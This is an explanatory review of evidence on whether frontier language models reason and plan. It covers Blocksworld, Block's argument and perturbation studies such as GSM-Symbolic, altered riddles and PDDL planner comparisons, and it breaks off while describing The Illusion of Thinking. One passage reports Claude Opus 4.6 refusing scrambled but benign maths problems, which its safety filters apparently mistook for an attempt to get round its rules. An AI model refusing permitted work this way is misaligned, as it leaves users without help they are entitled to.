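# Do frontier AI models reason and plan? What each kind of evidence can show

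## What reasoning, planning and pattern matching mean

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. They train it on a large share of the text people have put online, and most models then get further training to follow instructions. Researchers agree that the best models now solve hard problems. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Some researchers think models solve such problems by reasoning in a general way, others think they recombine patterns from their training data, and many hold a view in between.

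The strongest systems are reasoning models, which get an extra round of training. The idea came from prompting. In 2022, researchers found that a language model made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics if its prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to "think step by step" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay in Quanta Magazine, July 2026). With OpenAI's o1, in 2024, developers began to train models to write out their working without being asked. The text that a model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

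*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra training, using DeepSeek's R1 model as its example. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes attempts at each problem, each consisting of a trace followed by an answer. The program marks only the answer, not the trace, and reinforcement learning then makes attempts that end in right answers more likely. The name "reasoning trace" is common, but it doesn't establish whether the text explains the answer, and Kambhampati and colleagues would like the name dropped.

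Reasoning has many technical definitions, which share the idea of reaching a conclusion through steps that follow from one another. Planning means finding actions that lead from a start to a goal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers have mostly studied planning as inference over a model of the world. The planner has a description of what each action does and works out the consequences before acting. Planning is therefore reasoning about actions, and a planner can do some parts of it well and others badly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a test that covers eight of these parts, including naming the actions that are currently possible, working out the state that an action produces, judging whether a state is reachable, and checking whether a finished plan reaches its goal. The paper argues that the word "planning"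 covers two distinct abilities in language models, which is a reason to interpret any single planning score with care.

### Blocksworld and three ways to solve it

Blocksworld has been by far the most common example in planning research since the 1960s. Some blocks stand on a table, alone or in towers. A move takes one block from the top of a tower and puts it on another tower or on the table, and the task is to reach a given arrangement. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical use, but researchers use it because its problems are clear enough to support both theorems and experiments.

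Three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B beside them. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C. Because C is on A, C has to move to the table first. Then B goes onto C, and A onto B. A person who works this out is doing a small piece of reasoning, but a machine could produce the same three moves in very different ways.

One is a lookup table that stores a complete plan for every pair of start and goal arrangements. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, gives the number of arrangements as 13 for three blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. Any arrangement can be the start or the goal, so ten blocks give 58,941,091², or about 3.5 × 10^15 pairs. No model's training data has included more than a tiny fraction of these pairs. If a model solves new ten-block problems drawn at random, it is not looking up the plans in such a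 table.

Another is a fixed shortcut that puts every block on the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that this always works and takes at most two moves per block. A solver using it doesn't look ahead or compare alternatives, and could apply it to a thousand blocks as easily as to three.

The remaining method is to search over moves. The solver lists every legal move from the start and the arrangement each one leads to, then does the same from each of those arrangements, and continues until it reaches the goal. If it tries all one-move plans before any two-move plans, and so on, the first plan it finds is also a shortest one. With ten blocks, though, it may have to go through tens of millions of arrangements.

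Testing on fresh problems therefore rules out the table but doesn't distinguish the shortcut from the search, because both solve every fresh problem. In the three-block problem above, they also produce the same plan.

Plan length can help distinguish planning from the shortcut. Gupta and Nau have a five-block problem in which A stands on B on C, and D stands on E; the goal is A on E on B, with D on C. The shortcut takes six moves, but the problem can be solved in five: A to the table, B to the table, D onto C, E onto B, A onto E. A solver that starts by putting D on the table, which looks just as sensible, needs six. Choices like this make the domain hard. Finding a plan of any length is easy, but Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids a steep growth in work on the worst cases as blocks are added.

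But a solver can find a short plan without searching. A better shortcut moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and puts a block on the table only when it must. Gupta and Nau show that its plans are never more than twice the shortest possible length. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux tested simple methods with the same upper limit on large problems. The plans were well below that limit on average, and the methods could handle ten thousand blocks in a second. To get evidence of search, a tester needs to use many problems like the five-block one and count how often the solver finds the shortest plan.

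Changing the rules is a sharper test. Suppose the table has room for only three towers. The simple shortcut then fails, because the ten blocks can't all be placed directly on the table. A search works as before, with one more condition on which moves are legal.

### Why pattern matching is a matter of degree

In this debate, pattern matching means answering a problem based on its resemblance to training examples, using a procedure that fails when the resemblance is removed. The lookup table is the extreme case, because it needs an exact match. But if the solver also has one general rule, that the names of the blocks don't matter, it can rename the blocks in a standard order before looking anything up. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten blocks, so the table shrinks by about that factor, from 3.5 × 10^15 entries to roughly a billion, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

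This solver would pass a test on fresh ten-block problems, and it would pass again if the tester renamed every block. It still retrieves each plan whole, but it now matches on the problem's structure instead of its wording. Eighteen blocks would again make this impractical, since by the same arithmetic the solver would need about 5 × 10^19 entries. The put-everything-on-the-table shortcut stores almost nothing and works for any names and any number of blocks, but it also depends on a resemblance between problems, which is that the table is always big enough.

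There is no line between pattern matching and reasoning, so asking which one a model does is of limited use. It is more useful to ask whether the model's procedure still works when names change, problems get larger or rules differ. A model can handle one of these changes and fail on another. Claiming that it "merely" matches patterns is not very informative without specifying the resemblance the model depends on.

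### What behaviour can and cannot show

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues against a definition inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The definition equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

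Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers writing down every one in which one party's remarks are sensible. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour ends. Every reply is sensible, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it seems to show is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

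One objection is that nobody could build Block's table of stored conversations. By his rough figures, it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, which seems right. But the objection does matter to a researcher studying an actual model. A real system has limited memory, so its behaviour on enough fresh problems can rule out a pure table, as the Blocksworld results do. Such behaviour less easily rules out another machine Block mentions in passing, which stores far fewer conversations and uses a bag of tricks to cover the gaps. That hybrid is much closer to what critics suspect language models are.

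Not all philosophers accept the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is correct, well-chosen tests might be enough to judge whether a system is intelligent, without examining how it works. Block himself doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny intelligence to Martians because their psychology differs from ours. So evidence that a language model solves problems differently from people is not, by itself, evidence that it doesn't reason.

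A related distinction, between performance and competence, comes from linguistics. Performance is the score on a test, and competence is the general ability that the test is meant to measure. Block discusses Noam Chomsky's example that people can in principle understand sentences of any length, but distraction, boredom and limited memory stop them in practice. Similarly, a person who makes a mistake on move 60 of a long Blocksworld plan may still know how to solve such problems, and a model that reaches its output limit may also have the ability to solve them.

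A system can also perform well without the ability being tested. Kambhampati, writing for Communications of the ACM, gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first interviewers to ask it may have learned something about a candidate's analytical skill, but interviewers now mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions. A language model has been trained on nearly all of those lists. Systems with different abilities can therefore get the same score, whether it is high or low. Anyone who attributes a failure to performance rather than a lack of ability has to say something about the mechanism, such as how the system's memory limits affect its performance. Block makes this point against his opponents, and it applies equally to anyone who excuses a model's errors.

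### Four positions and what they predict

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has the most developed sceptical account. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval", because they rebuild a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves, though they can help a system that has outside checkers. They wrote this before reasoning models appeared. Kambhampati has since taken a milder position, telling Quanta Magazine that the models are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the trace to mumbling words to yourself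 to jog your memory. The words can make the right answer more likely to come next even if they don't describe any reasoning.

If he is right, scores should drop when a tester disguises a familiar problem by, for example, replacing the names of blocks and moves with unrelated words. Scores should also collapse beyond some number of steps, which he calls the inference horizon. Newer models would extend this horizon but not eliminate it. Progress should be fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and so provide the training signal. If a model did equally well on disguised problems, and on problems far longer than any in its training, that would be strong evidence against his view. "Somewhere in the middle" is compatible with either a modest drop or a modest success, so the size of the effect matters as much as its direction.

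Sébastien Bubeck, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, says of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", without proof-checking software. He attributes well-known reported failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have it. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiments on current models without outside tools. If he is right, the old failures should disappear and not return when the problems change. If the model reasons like a human, its trace should also contain the steps that produce the answer. That is hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. For the proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead.

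Bubeck also thinks it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue about why they can do it. This view is about priorities and implies nothing about how the models work. If a model proved an important new theorem, that would support the view however the model found the proof.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that reasoning models work and that the extra text improves their accuracy, but she worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons. A model might solve a puzzle through some accidental regularity in how the puzzles are drawn and get the same score as if it had found the intended rule. She grants that this need not matter everywhere. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, and biologists use it anyway. It matters most where nobody can check the result. If models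 are right for the wrong reasons, some correct answers will come with a wrong or irrelevant rule when a tester also asks for the rule, and accuracy will fall when the accidental regularity is removed. If models nearly always gave the intended rule and kept their accuracy, there would be much less reason to worry.

Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, cares less about the word "reasoning" than about whether a system is "able to apply an algorithm reliably". This is more a standard than a theory, but it can be tested. A system that meets it should get each step right however many steps there are, provided it has room to write them down. The standard is strict because small errors add up. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, and with no chance to correct a slip, a solver completes a 100-move plan about nine times in ten and a 1,000-move plan a little over a third of the time. Occasional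 slips in a sound procedure would produce this kind of gradual decline. They would not explain a model that solves shorter problems almost perfectly and then suddenly fails at a certain length. That model might lack the algorithm, or it might just have reached a limit on how much it can write.

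## Altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can test which resemblances a model depends on by taking a problem it already solves, changing something that should make no difference, and seeing whether its accuracy falls. The change can be a new name, new numbers, different wording, or an added irrelevant remark.

School arithmetic suits this kind of test, because a tester can produce new versions of a problem mechanically. GSM8K is a popular public collection of more than 8,000 such problems. In one of them, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The other toys add up to 48, so the answer is 14. A tester makes a template by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and listing the values that each blank can take. Two variants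 might read:

- Maria gets out 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings for her cousin. A new tube of balls brings the total to 62. How many balls were in the tube? (Answer: 14)
- Maria gets out 47 blocks, 26 stuffed animals and 38 rings for her cousin. A new tube of balls brings the total to 230. How many balls were in the tube? (Answer: 119)

The first variant changes only the names, and the second changes the numbers as well. Both require the same additions and subtraction as the original.

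### The GSM-Symbolic study

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which came out in October 2024 from a team mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and gave the 5,000 problems to 25 models. Twenty-one were open models, which anyone can download, and all of these were small even by the standards of the time. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

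Most scores fell, but by very different amounts. Gemma2-9b, a small Google model, solved 87 percent of the 100 originals and 79.1 percent of the variants. Changing only the names did not lower its score, changing only the numbers lowered it by about four points, and changing both lowered it by about eight. Llama3-8b, a Meta model of similar size, scored 74.0 percent on the originals and 74.6 percent on the variants. GPT-4o scored 95.0 and 94.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models with larger drops may have been affected by contamination, meaning that some of the original questions were in their training data.

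The researchers also made the problems longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 after ten minutes. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and another adds both that rate and a discount on large bills. With two such additions, Gemma2-9b's accuracy fell to 41.8 percent and GPT-4o's to 88.0, while o1-preview's stayed at 94.0. These results are weaker evidence about pattern matching, because the longer problems really are harder and any solver might make more mistakes on them.

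The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and an added clause states that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90.

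With such clauses added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 percent to 63.1 and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7 to 18.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn phrases into operations without understanding what the phrases mean, for example by multiplying when a problem mentions a "discount", whatever the context. They hypothesized more broadly that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

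GPT-4o's score barely changed when the problems were given new names and numbers, which doesn't fit this hypothesis well. But its score fell by almost a third when an irrelevant remark was added, as the hypothesis would predict. The support for the hypothesis from GPT-4o therefore depends heavily on whether the remarks really were irrelevant.

### Two re-examinations from 2026

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the 21 open models to see whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. A model that finds the phone-call problem hard will probably fail most of its 50 variants, so the 5,000 variants provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated problems would. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also treated the score on the original problems as exact when comparing it with scores on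 the variants, although it came from only 100 questions.

Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates how hard each of the 100 problems is for the language model. It also estimates how asking a variant instead of the original affects whether the answer is right, with a single estimate for all the problems together. If this second estimate is clearly negative, variants are harder even after allowing for the mix of easy and hard problems. To judge whether it was clearly negative, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 problems at random from the set with repeats allowed, and checked how often the effect changed direction.

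By this method, scores changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models at the usual 5 percent level. But testing 20 models gives 20 chances of a false alarm. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 showed a significant change, falling from 60.0 percent on the originals to 39.7 percent on the variants.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and with only 100 original questions, a real drop of five points is hard to distinguish from chance. So many drops could point to a shared cause, but they are weaker evidence than drops on separate sets of questions would be, because all the models answered the same questions and any luck in the choice of questions could affect them all.

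One likely shared cause is that the variants contain larger numbers. For example, the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print for Sophie's toys allows only totals of 100 or more and answers of 85 or more, while the original has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole set. Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked at this and thought it harmless, because models such as Gemma2-9b do four-digit sums almost perfectly when given only the sum. But when Długosz and colleagues included number size in their analysis, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

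The evidence is especially clear for phi-2, which could set up the new problems and whose errors were mostly in arithmetic. When it wrote its solution as a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63.0 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the variants. For two other models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learnt in training. They didn't test any model above 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they left out the irrelevant clauses.

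A separate re-run in March 2026 did cover the clauses, testing GPT-4o again along with Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had never released its set, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, which gave 945 usable questions. On all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was really irrelevant and kept only 117. It kept a clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month than the one in question, for example, but rejected one saying that some of a basketball player's three-point shots were later ruled to be worth two. On the 117 questions, accuracy dropped by between zero and two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

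GPT-4o was among the models that recovered, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The other explanation is that the models were reasonably guessing what the question meant. People rarely mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters, so a reader may assume the small ones don't count.

Several limitations call for caution. A machine wrote the clauses, and they may differ from Apple's. The judges also disagreed. Claude Opus would have kept 36 percent of the clauses and GPT-5.5 would have kept 12 percent, although the drop disappeared with either selection. More seriously, the judges deciding which clauses were fair were themselves language models. If the same remarks mislead both GPT-5.5 and the models under test, GPT-5.5 will reject exactly the questions that those models get wrong. One rejected clause gave a bag's weight last season, which a careful reader could easily ignore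 in a question about today's bags. Finally, with 117 questions, chance alone can move a score near 95 percent by about four points either way, so a small real drop could go unnoticed.

An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain all the errors. They put eight worked examples before each question, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. This should have shown that such clauses don't affect the answer. Llama3-8b still scored only 19.2 percent, against 18.6 without these examples, and Phi-3-medium did slightly worse with them. For these small models, at least, the errors seem to be partly the model's fault. The question is still open for GPT-4o and its successors. People who didn't write the clauses could help settle it by judging whether the clauses are ambiguous.

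### Tests in which a gap remains

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoid the problem of ambiguity by comparing variants of the same puzzle. Each variant says how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers changed only the two numbers, kept both at seven or below, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 got one version wrong nearly every time and another right nearly every time.

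Ambiguity can't explain that difference, because any doubt about whether Alice has half-siblings is the same whatever the numbers are. A lack of basic skills doesn't explain it either, because the models reliably worked out the total number of girls from the same description of the family, which is the same sum with the same answer. They didn't reliably recognise that the question about the brother calls for that sum.

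The reasoning models in the study, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their accuracy still varied a lot from one version to another. Both models date from early 2025, so the result is a reason to repeat the test on current models but little evidence of how they would do. The repeat would need new problems, because a good result on the published version could come from training on similar examples. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of the Alice problem, it went from almost no correct answers to a strong score.

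Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested people as well as newer models. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. A solver who relies on the question's resemblance to the original will still give an answer about the horse.

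Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times. They got 84.9 percent right on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. A hundred adults at Princeton University did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 percent right, compared with 50.5 percent on the real ones. In about nine in ten of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least, and it usually gave the plain answer.

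Some of the altered riddles are odd enough that a reader might well suspect a catch. One asks how a boat can be full of people when there is more than one person on board. Fascendini and colleagues dealt with this in part by accepting any logical answer, including some they hadn't expected. The human results address the concern better, because people mostly took the same questions at face value, so the wording can't account for most of the gap.

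To check whether the errors were linked to memory, the researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this pattern if remembered answers were interfering. It also fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval better than a general weakness at reasoning, which would not explain why models had the most trouble with altered versions of the riddles they had memorised best.

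The main limitation is that every model ran with its reasoning mode off, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore measures how current models answer without a long reasoning trace, while the human participants had no time limit. With such a trace, a model might account for the cowboy leaving on Monday.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, did test reasoning models with reasoning turned on. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some disguises are mild, such as putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems together word by word, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. When a disguise needed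 a rule to undo it, the prompt explained the rule.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 percent. Open models did much worse, with average drops of 47 percent for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. These refusals are failures for a user, but they aren't evidence about the model's mathematical reasoning.

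The other large drops are also hard to interpret. A model has to unscramble the problem before solving it, and because models read text in chunks of several letters, reversed words are difficult for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns, though its mathematical ability was presumably the same. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its output limit, and unscrambling uses up some of that limit. They describe the disguises as trivial for a person with pen and paper but report no human scores.

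To test models without the unscrambling step, they put several undisguised problems in one prompt and graded only the last answer. The open models they tested, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate when other problems came first, while the leading closed models lost less accuracy. Since the wording hadn't changed, the drop looks more like a limit on attention over long texts than a dependence on familiar wording.

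GPT-5.4's small drop in performance shows that it can follow an unfamiliar decoding rule and then work on the problem, which is a considerable ability. It doesn't show that the mathematics was new to the model, because unscrambling the problem recovers the original text of a published competition question, which may have been in its training data.

In multiple-choice questions, a tester can replace the correct option with "none of the other answers", so that a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar answer. This also makes the question harder, because the solver has to reject every other option instead of picking the best one. Linguistics puzzles ask the solver to work out the rules of a little-known language from a few translated sentences. A tester can respell all the words consistently, which is a form of obfuscation (replacing meaningful names with unfamiliar strings while keeping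 the logical structure). This removes any help from knowing the language, but the new spellings may also break into chunks that a model handles badly. In both cases, comparing how far human and model scores drop would be more informative than looking at the model's drop alone.

### Interpreting a drop

The score remaining after an alteration can be as informative as the drop. A model that had only memorized that Sophie bought 14 balls would get almost every version with new numbers wrong. Gemma2-9b still solved 79 percent of the variants, so it was not reciting answers. The eight points it lost could come from a method that works less reliably on unfamiliar details, or from ordinary mistakes in longer sums. A drop shows that accuracy depends on something the tester changed. Identifying the cause takes a second experiment that isolates it, such as having a computer do phi-2's sums or comparing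 well-remembered riddles with others, as Fascendini and colleagues did.

If a model's score doesn't drop, the model either doesn't depend on the feature that changed or depends on it too little for the test to detect. It may still depend on something else. A solver that had stored one procedure for each of the 100 GSM8K templates would pass with any names and numbers, just as the Blocksworld table with standardised names passes when a tester renames the blocks. It would fail only when the structure of the problem changed. GPT-4o's steady score on the variants rules out a detectable dependence on the original names and numbers, such as Sophie and her 62 toys, but it doesn't show how different a problem can be before the model's method stops working.

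All of these tests assume that the alteration makes no difference to someone who understands the problem. The only way to check that assumption is to test people on both versions. If they lose as much accuracy as the models do, the altered version is harder, and the drop isn't evidence of a weakness specific to models. Checking the items for ambiguity shows only whether the marking is fair. Ideally, several people who don't know how the models answered would judge whether each item is ambiguous, and the researchers would publish the items so that others could dispute those judgments.

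Fascendini and colleagues come closest to this because they report human scores, mark answers leniently and publish their list of riddles. Running the same riddles with reasoning switched on would show whether the gap affects current models in general or only when they answer without reasoning.

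## Planning problems and puzzles checked move by move

A formal planning task states all its rules, and a program can check every step of the answer, so people have much less room to disagree about it than about what a word problem means.

Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file describes the domain by listing the types of object, the facts that can hold about them, and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A second file gives the objects, starting state and goal of one task. In a delivery domain, driving a truck from Paris to London might require that the truck is in Paris and that a road connects the two cities. The effect is that the truck is in London and no longer in Paris.

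A program called a validator checks the plan. It starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and then updating the state. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met. Suppose a package and a truck are both in Paris, the package must be delivered to London, and a model proposes to drive to London, load the package and unload it. The validator accepts the drive but rejects the loading, because the package is still in Paris. It would accept any plan that works, including one that loads the package before driving and a longer one that makes a detour. A model is very unlikely to pass by luck, because a single illegal action anywhere in a long plan makes the whole plan fail.

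### Early results on PlanBench

Kambhampati's group built a test of this kind soon after GPT-3 came out. *PlanBench* (2022) has about 26,250 prompts based on Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics. Some prompts are obfuscated, with misleading words or random strings in place of the original names. The obfuscated Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld. A classical planning program treats the two versions as identical because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

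Early language models failed almost completely at Blocksworld problems when the usual names were replaced. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports tests that asked for a shortest plan. GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names, and a version trained to follow instructions solved eight. With random strings as names, they solved three and four, respectively. The models solved fewer problems than in ordinary Blocksworld, which suggested that they depended on what the names meant.

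*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) called OpenAI's o1 a huge improvement on earlier models, though still far from a perfect score. The model had more trouble with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 10 to 12 percent for o1-preview, rising to about 43 percent when it worked with outside planning software. It was also expensive to run, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argues that an ordinary language model combined with an outside checker could sometimes do as well as o1 for less money, with a guarantee that the accepted plans were correct.

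PlanBench is now too small to show much about the strongest models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways. A lookup table that ignored the blocks' names would need only a little over 2,000 plans to cover every five-block problem, by the same arithmetic used earlier for ten blocks.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Their results include models released as recently as early 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each, for a total of 360. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes.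 It had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a validator checked its plan.

For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, which are programs that search for plans systematically. LAMA is a common baseline, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per task.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. Of the older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

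Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, and whether its reasoning text identified the domain behind the random strings.

| Domain | Identified when obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, normal names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
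|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | Yes | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (deliveries) | Yes | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | No | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | No | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting and using spanners) | No | 30 | 45 | 44 |

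On tasks with normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 than Scorpion Maidu, and another set of tasks might reverse that lead. The lead also depends on the mix of domains, since Gemini was ahead in four and behind in four. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks. The best language model now seems about as good as a strong classical planner on these tasks, which is a very large improvement over GPT-3.5.

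The obfuscated results partly support Kambhampati's view, since every model that had solved any tasks solved fewer when the names were obfuscated. But the drop was 41 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and only 6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of Gemini's drop may have come from its token limit rather than from losing the meanings of the names, because it wrote much more reasoning text on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

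Recognising a disguised domain gave Gemini no visible advantage. With the disguise, it solved a net seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it identified (down from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (down from 141 to 134). If it had been using recalled knowledge of the domains, it should have lost less in the four it identified.

This comparison is rough, because the domains differ in difficulty and some of the changes are probably chance. For instance, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with the names obfuscated. Gemini might also have used its memory of a domain without naming the domain. The tasks were new, but all eight domains were public, so a model with one stored method per domain could also do well.

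The test also accepts any valid plan, however long. Gemini's reasoning text shows that in Blocksworld it often used the shortcut of putting every block on the table, which requires no search but takes great reliability when there are many blocks. Sokoban has no comparable shortcut, since one bad push can block the way to a solution. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task requires a shortest plan.

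Classical planners also need far less hardware. They typically solve these tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most famous negative result came from a team at Apple in June 2025, and newspapers including the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

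- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers along a row with one empty space. This takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
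- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, and also tested the reasoning model o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

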